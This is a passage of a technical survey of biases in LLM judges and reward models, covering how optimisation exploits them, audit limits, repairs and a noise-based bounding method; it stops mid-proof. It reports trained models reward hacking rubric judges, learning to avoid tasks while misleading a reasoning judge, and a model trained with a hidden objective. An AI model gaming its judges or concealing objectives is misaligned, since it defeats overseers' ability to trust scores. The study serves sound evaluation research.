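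Judges with the same RMS shift can differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit. If another judge also had an RMS shift of 0.32 but its shifts followed a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 tries would gain about 1 point on average, compared with 4.9 points for the judge with the rare large shift.

### JudgeBench-Pro, a test set made by selection

Lai and colleagues used selection of this kind to build a harder test for judges, JudgeBench-Pro. They started from the 620 pairs in JudgeBench and had a model rewrite each wrong answer once for each of ten biases that BiasScope had found. From these 6,200 variants they kept the 1,341 on which a filter model, Qwen3-32B, chose the wrong answer in both orders. Human annotators then removed 163 pairs in which the two answers reached the same result, leaving 1,178.

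Those 163 pairs are 12% of the variants that passed the filter. In an earlier, unfiltered sample of rewritten pairs, a model found matching results in 8.5%. Different checkers produced the two figures, but a higher rate after filtering makes sense, because selecting inputs on which a judge looks wrong also selects inputs with faulty labels. Human checks therefore matter more after a search.

Lai and colleagues then tested five larger judges, all from 2024 or 2025:

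| Judge | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% | 24.1 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% | 8.5 |

The paper describes its headline figure of 25.9% both as the average error rate on JudgeBench-Pro and as the increase over JudgeBench. Only the increase fits the detailed results, in which the average error rate rose from 27.4% on JudgeBench to 53.2% on JudgeBench-Pro, a difference of 25.9 percentage points before rounding.

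These error rates don't estimate how often the judges fail on ordinary inputs, because the filter kept only about a fifth of the variants. It may also have kept the harder questions, on which judges would have made more mistakes even without the rewriting. A comparison with the unedited versions of the same questions would separate the effect of the rewriting from that of question difficulty, but the table compares JudgeBench-Pro with all 620 original pairs.

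The ten biases came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, yet the rewrites also misled much larger judges from other companies. Biases can therefore transfer between judges, and someone with no access to a commercial judge can search on a small free model instead. It is less clear how much the small model's biases contributed, because the 32-billion-parameter filter might have found effective rewrites among almost any ten styles. Running the same filter on ten arbitrary styles would help settle this.

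### Choosing the best answer is also a search

A developer can exploit a judge's bias without meaning to. In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. The developer wants the best answer, but the procedure also favours answers that the judge overrates.

A simple model shows what this can do to merit. Suppose the merit of the sampled answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The judge measures merit perfectly, except that it gives a random 0.4% of answers 5 points too many. The expected results for the winning answer, in points above the average merit, are roughly these:

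| Answers sampled | Winner's score | Winner's merit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 0.9 |

As more answers are sampled, the judge's score for the winner keeps rising, but the winner's merit peaks at around 50 samples and then falls, because an overrated answer is increasingly likely to win. With thousands of samples, merit would recover, since the winner would be the best of many overrated answers. It wouldn't recover if the judge overrated only worthless answers.

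In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves for reward models. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human opinion. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, optimised answers against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed

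R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes the early gain and β how quickly it erodes, and both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

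Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in merit. If merit X and the judge's error Z are independent and normally distributed, a share Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in merit. With variances of 1 and 0.25, each extra point of score brings an average of 0.8 points of merit, however long the search goes on. Merit can fall only if large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, as in the model above, or if the errors are related to merit.

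Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to this picture. They prove that the real gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of merit among answers, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling, and more data raises it only slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons lifts the limit set by the data by about 11%. The proof assumes normally distributed merit, but a formula of this type also fitted their experiments with real reward models closely.

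### Training against LLM judges and rubrics

A judge that applies a written rubric has similar problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

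Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

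The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix was almost the same. Both gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met, inferred claims that the answer didn't make, and accepted a related point instead of the required one. If these weaknesses are common to LLM judges, the panel may have them too, and the reported shares would then be too low. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

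A stronger judge also can't fix an incomplete rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and training made answers longer, with more claims, including more false ones. The rubric defines merit here, so this isn't a bias in the judge, but the developer still gets a worse model with a higher score.

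In most training runs nobody knows all the judge's biases, so it is hard to tell when a model begins to exploit one. To make this visible, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave an answer a bonus of 0.5 whenever it showed a chosen feature, such as praising itself, and also recorded the judge's score without the bonus. They tested four such biases on each of two datasets.

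The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It did so earlier when good answers already tended to contain the favored feature, perhaps because training then rewarded the feature along with the quality of the answer. Six runs are weak evidence for this pattern. Exploiting the bias could make the model much worse at its task. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

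The bias was also present in the other two runs, but the model didn't exploit it before training ended. A training run that goes well therefore doesn't show that a judge is free of biases.

Tuning a prompt can have the same effect without changing a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an automatic optimiser learned which words a judge favoured and rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with them. It also reports that a judge can overfit to the examples used to tune it. The judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the small tuning set, but only 51.9% of the full set.

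### When a second judge is fooled as well

Checking the results with another judge can fail to catch exploitation, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, used those judges to train other models, and then had GPT-OSS-120B score the results.

Some of the small judges scored answers directly. Models trained with them earned higher and higher scores from the small judge, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B began to fall. Other small judges reasoned before scoring, and models trained with those also scored very well with GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to avoid the task systematically and make this look proper.

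One of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, also beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge. It ranked above o4-mini. Transfer to GPT-OSS-120B is not very surprising, because the small judge had learned from that model's reasoning. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but OpenAI made both it and GPT-OSS-120B, so the result is weaker evidence about judges from other companies.

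Using several judges may not solve the problem either. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that ensembles of reward models reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

### Which weakness training exploits first

A model can exploit a weakness only if it sometimes produces answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept as correct solutions to mathematics problems. For each kind they calculated its "exposure",

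N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p the share of the model's answers that are of this kind, and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of such answers that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a kind that makes up 4% of answers and passes 30% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A kind that passes 90% of the time but makes up only 0.3% of answers earns about 0.7.

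The model being trained exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The kind of exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from exploitation. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (0.979 against 0.933) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one.

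Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. When few answers earn a reward, each one that does influences the model more, about 2.6 times as much in these runs.

Exposure helps a developer decide which weakness to fix first, but a low value offers only temporary safety. The original model gave such worthless answers 19 times in 174,760, so the researchers had to add examples to its earlier training before it exploited any weakness. A different model, or one with different training data, could produce them more often. The evidence comes from one small model and 14 kinds of answer that were already known.

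### What happens after a repair

Fixing one weakness in the judge doesn't stop the optimiser from exploiting another. It still moves toward whatever gets the most reward, and once one shortcut stops working, that becomes the next best shortcut.

Lyu and colleagues tested this by using a rule to reject one kind of worthless answer throughout training. In two runs, the rule blocked the kind that the judge accepted most readily. The model hadn't been exploiting that kind first, and blocking it didn't change which kind the model exploited first. In two other runs, the rule blocked the kind that the model had exploited first in an earlier run. The model exploited another kind instead, with a delay of only 10 of the 300 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

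After a preliminary experiment produced answers designed to win high scores, Liu and colleagues added a rule and other safeguards to the judge's prompt. The models they then trained still learned to mislead the judge.

Repeated repair would eventually succeed if a judge had a fixed number of weaknesses and no repair created new ones. There is little evidence on whether this happens in practice. BiasScope found fewer new biases with each round of searching, but Lai and colleagues didn't repair the judge between rounds, and they found more biases when they used larger datasets. They later retrained two judges on examples of the biases, but they measured the judges' error rates instead of searching for biases again.

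After retraining, Mistral-7B's error rate on reasoning questions fell from 10.9% to 5.1%, but its error rate on safety questions rose from 13.6% to 20.2%. Training on the same data without the bias examples raised the safety error rate even more, to 22.9%, so the rest of the data probably caused the increase.

Some developers try to reduce what the optimiser can exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and repair defects in a rubric before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the model does not always optimise against the same rubric.

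Some bias may remain even if a search finds nothing after a repair. If 1,000 independent random tries all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such tries would succeed. At a rate just below that limit, 10,000 tries would still produce about 30 successes, and a different search method might succeed more often.

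## Where testing for named biases stops

An audit usually tests a judge for a list of named biases, using a perturbation for each one, such as adding a fake citation. These audits have found large effects in widely used judges. But a judge can pass one and still be badly biased, and more testing would address only some of the reasons why.

### Two audits

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built an early audit called CALM, which covers twelve biases. Some concern the text of an answer, such as its length, its emotional tone or a fake citation in it. Others concern what surrounds the answer, such as its position, the name of the model behind it, the author's social identity or a claim that 90% of people prefer it. In most tests, the judge picks the better of two answers, then chooses again after a language model edits one of them or the auditors add a line to the judge's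 instructions.

The main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing is edited, so Ye and colleagues also ran each judge twice on unchanged pairs and recorded how often the two verdicts matched. The robustness rate means little without this second figure. Claude 3.5 kept 91.4% of its verdicts when the instructions mentioned an author's social identity, almost the same as the 91.5% it kept when nothing changed. It kept only 61.0% when the instructions mentioned that most people preferred one answer. The six judges are all from 2024 or earlier, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

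The robustness rate also doesn't measure the direction of the changes. In the identity test, Claude changed about 13 of its 150 verdicts, for a robustness rate of 91.4%. The rate would be the same whether those changes split about evenly between the two directions or all went the same way. An even split would look like noise, but 13 changes in the same direction would be strong evidence of bias, since that would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 audits.

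Xu and colleagues ran a larger audit in 2026, testing seven judges for seven types of bias on nine benchmarks. They took 500 questions from each benchmark and, for each bias type, made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer, 63,000 in all. They recorded the average change in score on a ten-point scale, so their results do show the direction of each bias.

### What a clean result covers

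The size of a bias can depend heavily on the subject. These are some of the average shifts that Xu and colleagues measured for one judge, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Change | GSM8K (school mathematics) | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | PubMedQA (biomedicine) | BBQ (social stereotypes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author belongs to a disliked group | −0.55 | −0.77 | −0.56 | −2.03 |
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | −1.21 | −2.46 | −1.03 | −1.75 |
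| Unfavourable authority cue | −0.41 | −0.42 | −1.25 | −1.05 |
| Answer has been carefully revised | +0.41 | +0.62 | +1.08 | +0.74 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.07 points, so chance can't explain the gap between 0.55 and 2.03. Someone who audited this judge only on mathematics would conclude that a disliked author lowers an answer's score by about half a point, but the drop is almost four times as large on questions about stereotypes. The average over all nine benchmarks, 0.94 points, is too high for mathematics and too low for questions about stereotypes.

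The ranking of the biases also differs between benchmarks. The reviewers' note did the most damage on six of the nine, the disliked author on two and the authority cue on one. A developer who audits the judge on a single subject may therefore fix the wrong bias first. Auditing the judge on the questions it will be used on avoids this, as long as those questions don't change later.

CALM can't reveal such differences, because it tests each bias on only one dataset. Ye and colleagues conclude that bias is more pronounced on human preference data than on factual questions, where one answer is more clearly better. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested different biases on the two kinds of data, so the gap could instead come from differences between the biases.

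Passing an audit also doesn't rule out biases that the audit didn't test for. All seven of Xu and colleagues' bias types have close counterparts in CALM, and neither audit includes formatting. Yet in four of the five judges Soumik tested, the preference for markdown was stronger than any preference for position or length. A judge with a strong preference for bullet points could have passed both audits.

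Testing can miss even a bias on the list if the test doesn't resemble real use. Soumik tested for position bias by showing judges the same answer twice. No judge favoured either position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and he calls position bias negligible. But a judge that sees two identical answers can declare a tie. When the answers differ, position seems to matter more. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 87.4% of pairs, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second answer. These models are newer than Soumik's, so the comparison isn't exact, but their age would explain the difference only if newer models were more biased.

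Verdicts are also less stable when a judge has more answers to compare. Most of the judges in CALM kept fewer than half of their verdicts when the order of three or four answers changed. Some of that drop is expected, because a longer list gives a verdict more ways to change.

### How many tests an audit needs

The arithmetic of repeated tries applies to auditors too. If a bias affects 1% of inputs, 300 random tests miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Rarer biases need far more tests:

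| Tests | Chance of missing a bias that affects 1% of inputs | Chance of missing a bias that affects 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 22% | 86% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 3,000 | almost zero | 5% |

CALM used between 150 and 500 examples for each bias.

This calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise an affected input as soon as they see it. Because judges are noisy, auditors usually look at the average shift, which dilutes a rare bias. If a bias adds 5 points to 1% of answers, the average shift is only 0.05 points. Xu and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for their scores. With that much variation, a conventional test at the 5% level would need about 7,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Comparing the two scores for each answer could reduce this number. Looking at the largest individual shifts would help even more, provided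 that random noise rarely moves the judge's score by 5 points.

For this reason, a useful audit reports the smallest effect it could reliably detect. Soumik compared several ways of reducing bias on 400 pairs of answers and calculated that he could reliably detect a change of 4 to 5 percentage points in agreement with human verdicts. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs, so detecting a one-point change would take roughly 6,400 to 10,000. He found small gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o that weren't statistically significant. With only 400 pairs, the true gains could be zero or large enough to be useful.

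An audit of many biases also needs a stricter significance threshold, just as an automated search does. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Soumik made 20 comparisons, found five p-values below 0.05, and then applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one is above its limit. Two of the five p-values were below 0.0001, and the others were 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.011. Three results survive, because 0.0009 is below its limit of 0.0028 but 0.004 is above its limit of 0.0029. One passage of the paper gives the number as two, which doesn't fit these p-values.

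The number of questions each test needs grows slowly as the number of tests increases. Xu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B contain 126 average shifts, one for each combination of bias type, direction and benchmark. With a Bonferroni correction, testing each shift would take about 2.4 times as many questions as a single uncorrected test with the same chance of finding a real effect. For 10,000 biases, the factor is only about 3.7. Most of the work would come from running 10,000 tests, and someone would first have to think of 10,000 biases.

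### Why scores alone can't separate bias from merit

Some biases would escape even an auditor with unlimited data. Suppose a judge's score for an answer x is the sum of merit and bias:

s(x) = m(x) + b(x).

Now take any function c(x), add it to merit and subtract it from bias:

m′(x) = m(x) + c(x) and b′(x) = b(x) − c(x).

The sum is still s(x) for every answer. Both accounts fit every score the judge has given or will give, so no number of scores can show which is right. If a judge gives a plain answer 7 and a bulleted answer 8, the bulleted answer may be one point better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add a point for bullets.

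A perturbation test gets around this by making an assumption about merit. If the change T leaves merit as it was, then m(T(x)) = m(x), and merit cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other:

s(T(x)) − s(x) = b(T(x)) − b(x).

If an edit changes an answer's merit, the difference in scores includes that change, and the auditor will mistake it for bias. For four of their seven bias types, Xu and colleagues avoided this risk by adding a separate line and leaving the answer's text untouched. For the other three, a language model edited the answer. Human raters confirmed that the edits for length and tone preserved quality, but they didn't check the citations that the model inserted. If a citation is invented, a judge that lowers the score may be applying the rubric correctly.

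Even when merit stays the same, the test measures only the difference in bias between the two versions. If a bulleted answer scores 0.6 points more than a plain one, the judge may be overrating the first, underrating the second, or both. A bias that affects both versions equally cancels out, just as merit does. For example, if a judge gives every confident answer two extra points, a test that only adds bullets to confident answers won't detect those points.

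*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about training classifiers. The goal is a classifier that uses invariant features and ignores spurious ones. Invariant features determine the correct label in the same way everywhere, while a spurious feature's link to the label varies between environments, such as the places or periods in which the data were collected. *ZIN* shows that if the data come from several environments but nobody recorded which environment each example came from, no one can tell from the data alone which features are invariant.

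Their example uses two features and a label, each with two possible values. We can think of the features as the shape of a handwritten digit and its colour. Over the whole dataset, the shape matches the label 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time. Two quite different processes could have produced these data:

- The shape determines the label, with 75% reliability. The colour merely follows the label, 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
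- The colour determines the label, with 85% reliability. The shape merely follows the label, 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The pooled data are identical in both cases. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only the shape matches in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. With environment labels, it is easy to tell which feature is spurious, because the invariant feature is equally reliable in both environments and the spurious one isn't. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that any pooled data in which spurious features play a part could also have been generated with a different choice of invariant features.

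They also tested this with images. EIIL, which guesses the environments from the data, reached 67.2% accuracy on new images when shape was the invariant feature, but only 17.8% when colour was. A method given the true environment labels reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively. EIIL's built-in assumptions happened to suit the first dataset, and its users could not have told from the data that those assumptions were wrong for the second.

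An auditor who has only answers and verdicts faces a similar problem, although the theorem doesn't directly cover LLM judges. The records don't show which features are part of merit, so the auditor needs information from elsewhere. Lin and colleagues use extra variables, such as the time or place of each observation, and prove when these are enough. In a perturbation test, the extra information is the auditor's claim that two answers have equal merit. The auditor can also make that claim about random rewrites, so unnamed biases can still be measured.

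### Whether a warning helps with unnamed biases

Once an audit has found a bias, the simplest fix is to tell the judge about it. Yin and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on seven biases, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 26B as judges. In the first, the judge reads a description of the bias and a warning about it before deciding. In the second, called self-debiasing, the judge reaches a verdict, checks it for signs of the named bias, and then decides again.

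Adding a warning about the bias to the prompt helped in only 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, and it made results worse in seven. A warning raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% when wrong answers contained fabricated citations and other signs of authority, but all three judges did slightly worse when warned about formatting.

Self-debiasing was more reliable, helping in 20 of the 21 combinations by up to 15 percentage points. For most of the biases, the researchers measured accuracy on the altered pairs, which counts mistakes of every kind. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving the judge a second look rather than reducing its bias.

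Yin and colleagues also tested what happens when the critique doesn't name a bias. They asked Claude to consider whether "any systematic bias" had influenced its verdict, and compared the results with those of a critique aimed at the right bias. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, except for position, where they are the percentage of verdicts that stay the same in both orders:

| Bias | No critique | Critique for any bias | Critique for the named bias |
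|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 87.4 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Authority | 78.8 | 80.8 | 84.4 |
| Length | 94.0 | 94.8 | 98.6 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 | 95.4 | 97.4 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 97.4 | 98.4 |

The researchers' conclusion that a general critique is nearly as effective as a specific one holds for position and sentiment. For the other five biases taken together, the general critique produced only about a fifth of the improvement that the specific critiques did. Differences of less than a point mean little, because the specific critique for position has a different score, 91.8%, in another of their tables.

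This experiment is also an easy test of how a critique handles unknown biases. The prompt didn't name the bias, but researchers had already written about most of those tested, and Claude may have learned about them in training. A preference for triple spaces would be much harder for it to recognise. Claude can also notice the relevant feature and still miss the bias. In the authority test, it typically recognised in its critique that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased.

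Training a separate model to detect bias doesn't solve the problem either. Yin and colleagues tested RBD-8B, a detector that other researchers had trained on four of the seven biases. On the other three, it produced worse results than ordinary prompting in five of nine cases. Unfamiliar biases may not fully explain this, because the detector also made all three judges less consistent on position, which was one of the biases it was trained on.

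*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) makes the stronger claim that its method, which intervenes on neurons in a reward model that are linked to specific biases, can also reduce unknown biases. This claim appears in a discussion of sample answers, which can illustrate it but can't establish it.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

A repair can also make an unlisted bias worse. The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition, where Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, trained classifiers to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. An ordinary classifier lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy when only the object was misleading, and about 15 when only the background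 was.

The researchers then tried four training methods that reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut if someone labels it. When only one shortcut was labelled, every method made the classifier rely more on the other. With only the background labelled, the loss caused by a misleading object rose from 11 points to between 14 and 36. With only the object labelled, the loss caused by a misleading background rose from 15 points to between 19 and 60. Both losses fell when both shortcuts were labelled, but that requires knowing about both shortcuts beforehand.

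Reward models can show similar effects. Fein and colleagues found that trying to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can create the opposite bias, so that the model prefers a concise wrong answer to a correct one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training a language model with a repaired reward. They trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers, running each setting four times.

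With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open factual questions but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty caused none of this damage, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers think the penalty shifted the training pressure from length to confidence. That may be right, but shorter answers may also have become less accurate for other reasons, such as leaving out useful reasoning.

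An audit of the repaired reward model could miss this, because it uses a fixed set of answers. Training moves a model towards

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β),

where π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, R is the reward, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. The result therefore depends on which answers the original model tends to give, and a fixed set of answers need not contain that information.

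Lamparth and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They constructed four starting models that share the same reward model, the same repair and the same audit data. After training, the repair has a different effect in each case:

- It improves the answers without strengthening another bias.
- It improves the answers but changes how strongly another bias shows up in them.
- It changes another bias and doesn't improve the answers.
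- It makes the answers worse without changing another bias.

Every score computed from the audit data is the same in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true merit of every answer in the audit.

A published correction for length bias shows how an audit can mislead. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on one benchmark. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the link between reward and length was stronger than before.

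Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can tell the four cases apart from the answers of models trained with and without the repair. The auditor must measure the true quality of those answers and every other bias of interest. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with all this evidence. Even that evidence would cover only the biases the auditor chose to measure, so an unknown bias could still have grown.

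Most of this evidence concerns classifiers and reward models. It is less clear whether warning an LLM judge about one bias strengthens others, because Yin and colleagues tested each warning only on the bias it described.

### Audits without a list

Auditors can also investigate a model without being told what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things they supposedly reward by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internals. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and didn't find the objective.

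Four teams are too few to show how much the difference in access mattered, but a customer who pays for a commercial judge usually has the same access as the unsuccessful team. The teams also knew they were in an exercise, so they had more reason to keep looking than an auditor who expects to find nothing wrong.

This exercise, like tests of automated searches that use planted biases, mainly shows how well auditors find problems that resemble the planted one. In the worst case, no audit of this kind may be enough. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant behaviour that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find.

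## Average bias-boundedness: definition, algorithm and proof

In March 2026, Feuer and colleagues published average bias-boundedness, a method that limits how far a judge's scores can move, whatever the cause. An auditor, by contrast, tries to find out which features move the scores. Feuer and colleagues propose the method for biases that are unknown or that someone discovers by searching. It requires neither human labels nor access to the judge's internals. Guarantees of this kind are still rare. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) describes controlling judge biases with theoretical guarantees as an open challenge.

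### Contexts, neighbours and sensitivity

As before, f is the judge and D is the whole batch of questions and answers it scores. Feuer and colleagues call D the judgment context. The number of scores is d.

A neighbouring context D′ is a perturbed version of that batch. The neighbour generator T is the random procedure that produces D′. It might, for instance, pick a new layout for each answer at random. Some neighbours will move the scores a lot and others hardly at all, so the method uses a kind of average, the root-mean-square (RMS) sensitivity:

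S = √( E‖f(D) − f(D′)‖² ).

The double bars stand for ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the scores. E is the average over the neighbours that T produces. Suppose T produces three neighbours equally often, and they change the scores of three answers by (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The squared distances are 2, 0 and 1, which average to 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

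The developer doesn't publish the raw scores f(D) but a modified list M(D), with some random noise added. M is average bias-bounded with tolerance τ and failure probability δ if

Pr[ ‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ ] ≤ δ.

The probability covers both the random choice of neighbour and the noise. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, if T had supplied another version of the batch, there is at least a 99% chance that the published scores would have been within 0.5 of those for the original. This distance is measured across the whole list, so in a batch of 500, a single score could change by 0.5, or every score by about 0.022.

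### Why an average, and why a single batch

The method borrows from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about people without exposing anyone's data. Bun and Steinke (2019), in *Average-Case Averages*, describe its most basic technique, adding noise in proportion to a statistic's global sensitivity. This is the largest change that altering one person's record could cause in any possible dataset. It is often far too pessimistic because it covers datasets that look nothing like the real one. For example, if the records can be arbitrarily large numbers, altering one can change their mean by any amount, so the mean's global sensitivity is infinite.

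A narrower measure, local sensitivity, is the largest change in the result that altering one record of the actual dataset could cause. It is never larger than global sensitivity, but noise scaled to it doesn't guarantee privacy. As Bun and Steinke explain, two datasets that differ by one record can have very different local sensitivities, so the amount of noise may leak information about which dataset produced the result. Privacy researchers therefore use compromises such as smooth sensitivity, which is never smaller than local sensitivity and changes only gradually when one record is altered.

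A developer who evaluates models usually has no such secret to keep. Feuer and colleagues can therefore fix one context and measure sensitivity there, without considering every batch the judge might have received. But the guarantee then holds only for that batch and that generator, so the developer has to measure again for a new set of answers.

Average bias-boundedness also uses the RMS change instead of the largest one, because a worst-case bound has to allow for every score moving across the whole scale. For 500 scores on a scale from 1 to 10, that is a Euclidean distance of 9√500, or about 201, even if the judge's scores usually move by only a few hundredths of a point.

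### The algorithm

The developer first chooses τ and δ, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the judge on the original batch to get the scores f(D).
2. Draw m neighbours, D′₁ to D′ₘ, from T and run the judge on each of them.
3. Estimate the sensitivity as S = √( (1/m) Σ‖f(D) − f(D′ᵢ)‖² ).
4. Split the failure probability in half, with δ/2 for the bias and δ/2 for the noise.
5. Check the precondition τ > S√(2/δ). If it fails, shrink the scores as described below, or choose a larger τ or δ.
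6. Compute the largest standard deviation that the noise may have:

σ_max = ( τ − S√(2/δ) ) / √( 2( d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ) ) ),

where log is the natural logarithm.

7. Add independent random noise to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most σ_max, and publish the result.

The second step takes most of the computation. With 20 neighbours for each of 500 answers, the judge has to score 10,500 answers, including the originals. Using fewer neighbours reduces the computation but makes the estimate less reliable. The theorem assumes that the true sensitivity is used, and Feuer and colleagues warn that an estimate may be too low, which could push the real failure probability above δ. They recommend drawing many neighbours or adding a safety margin to the estimate.

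### Why the bound holds

Let Δ = f(D) − f(D′) be the change in the raw scores. The mechanism adds noise Z to the scores for D and independent noise Z′ to those for D′. If B = Z − Z′, the published scores differ by

M(D) − M(D′) = Δ + B.

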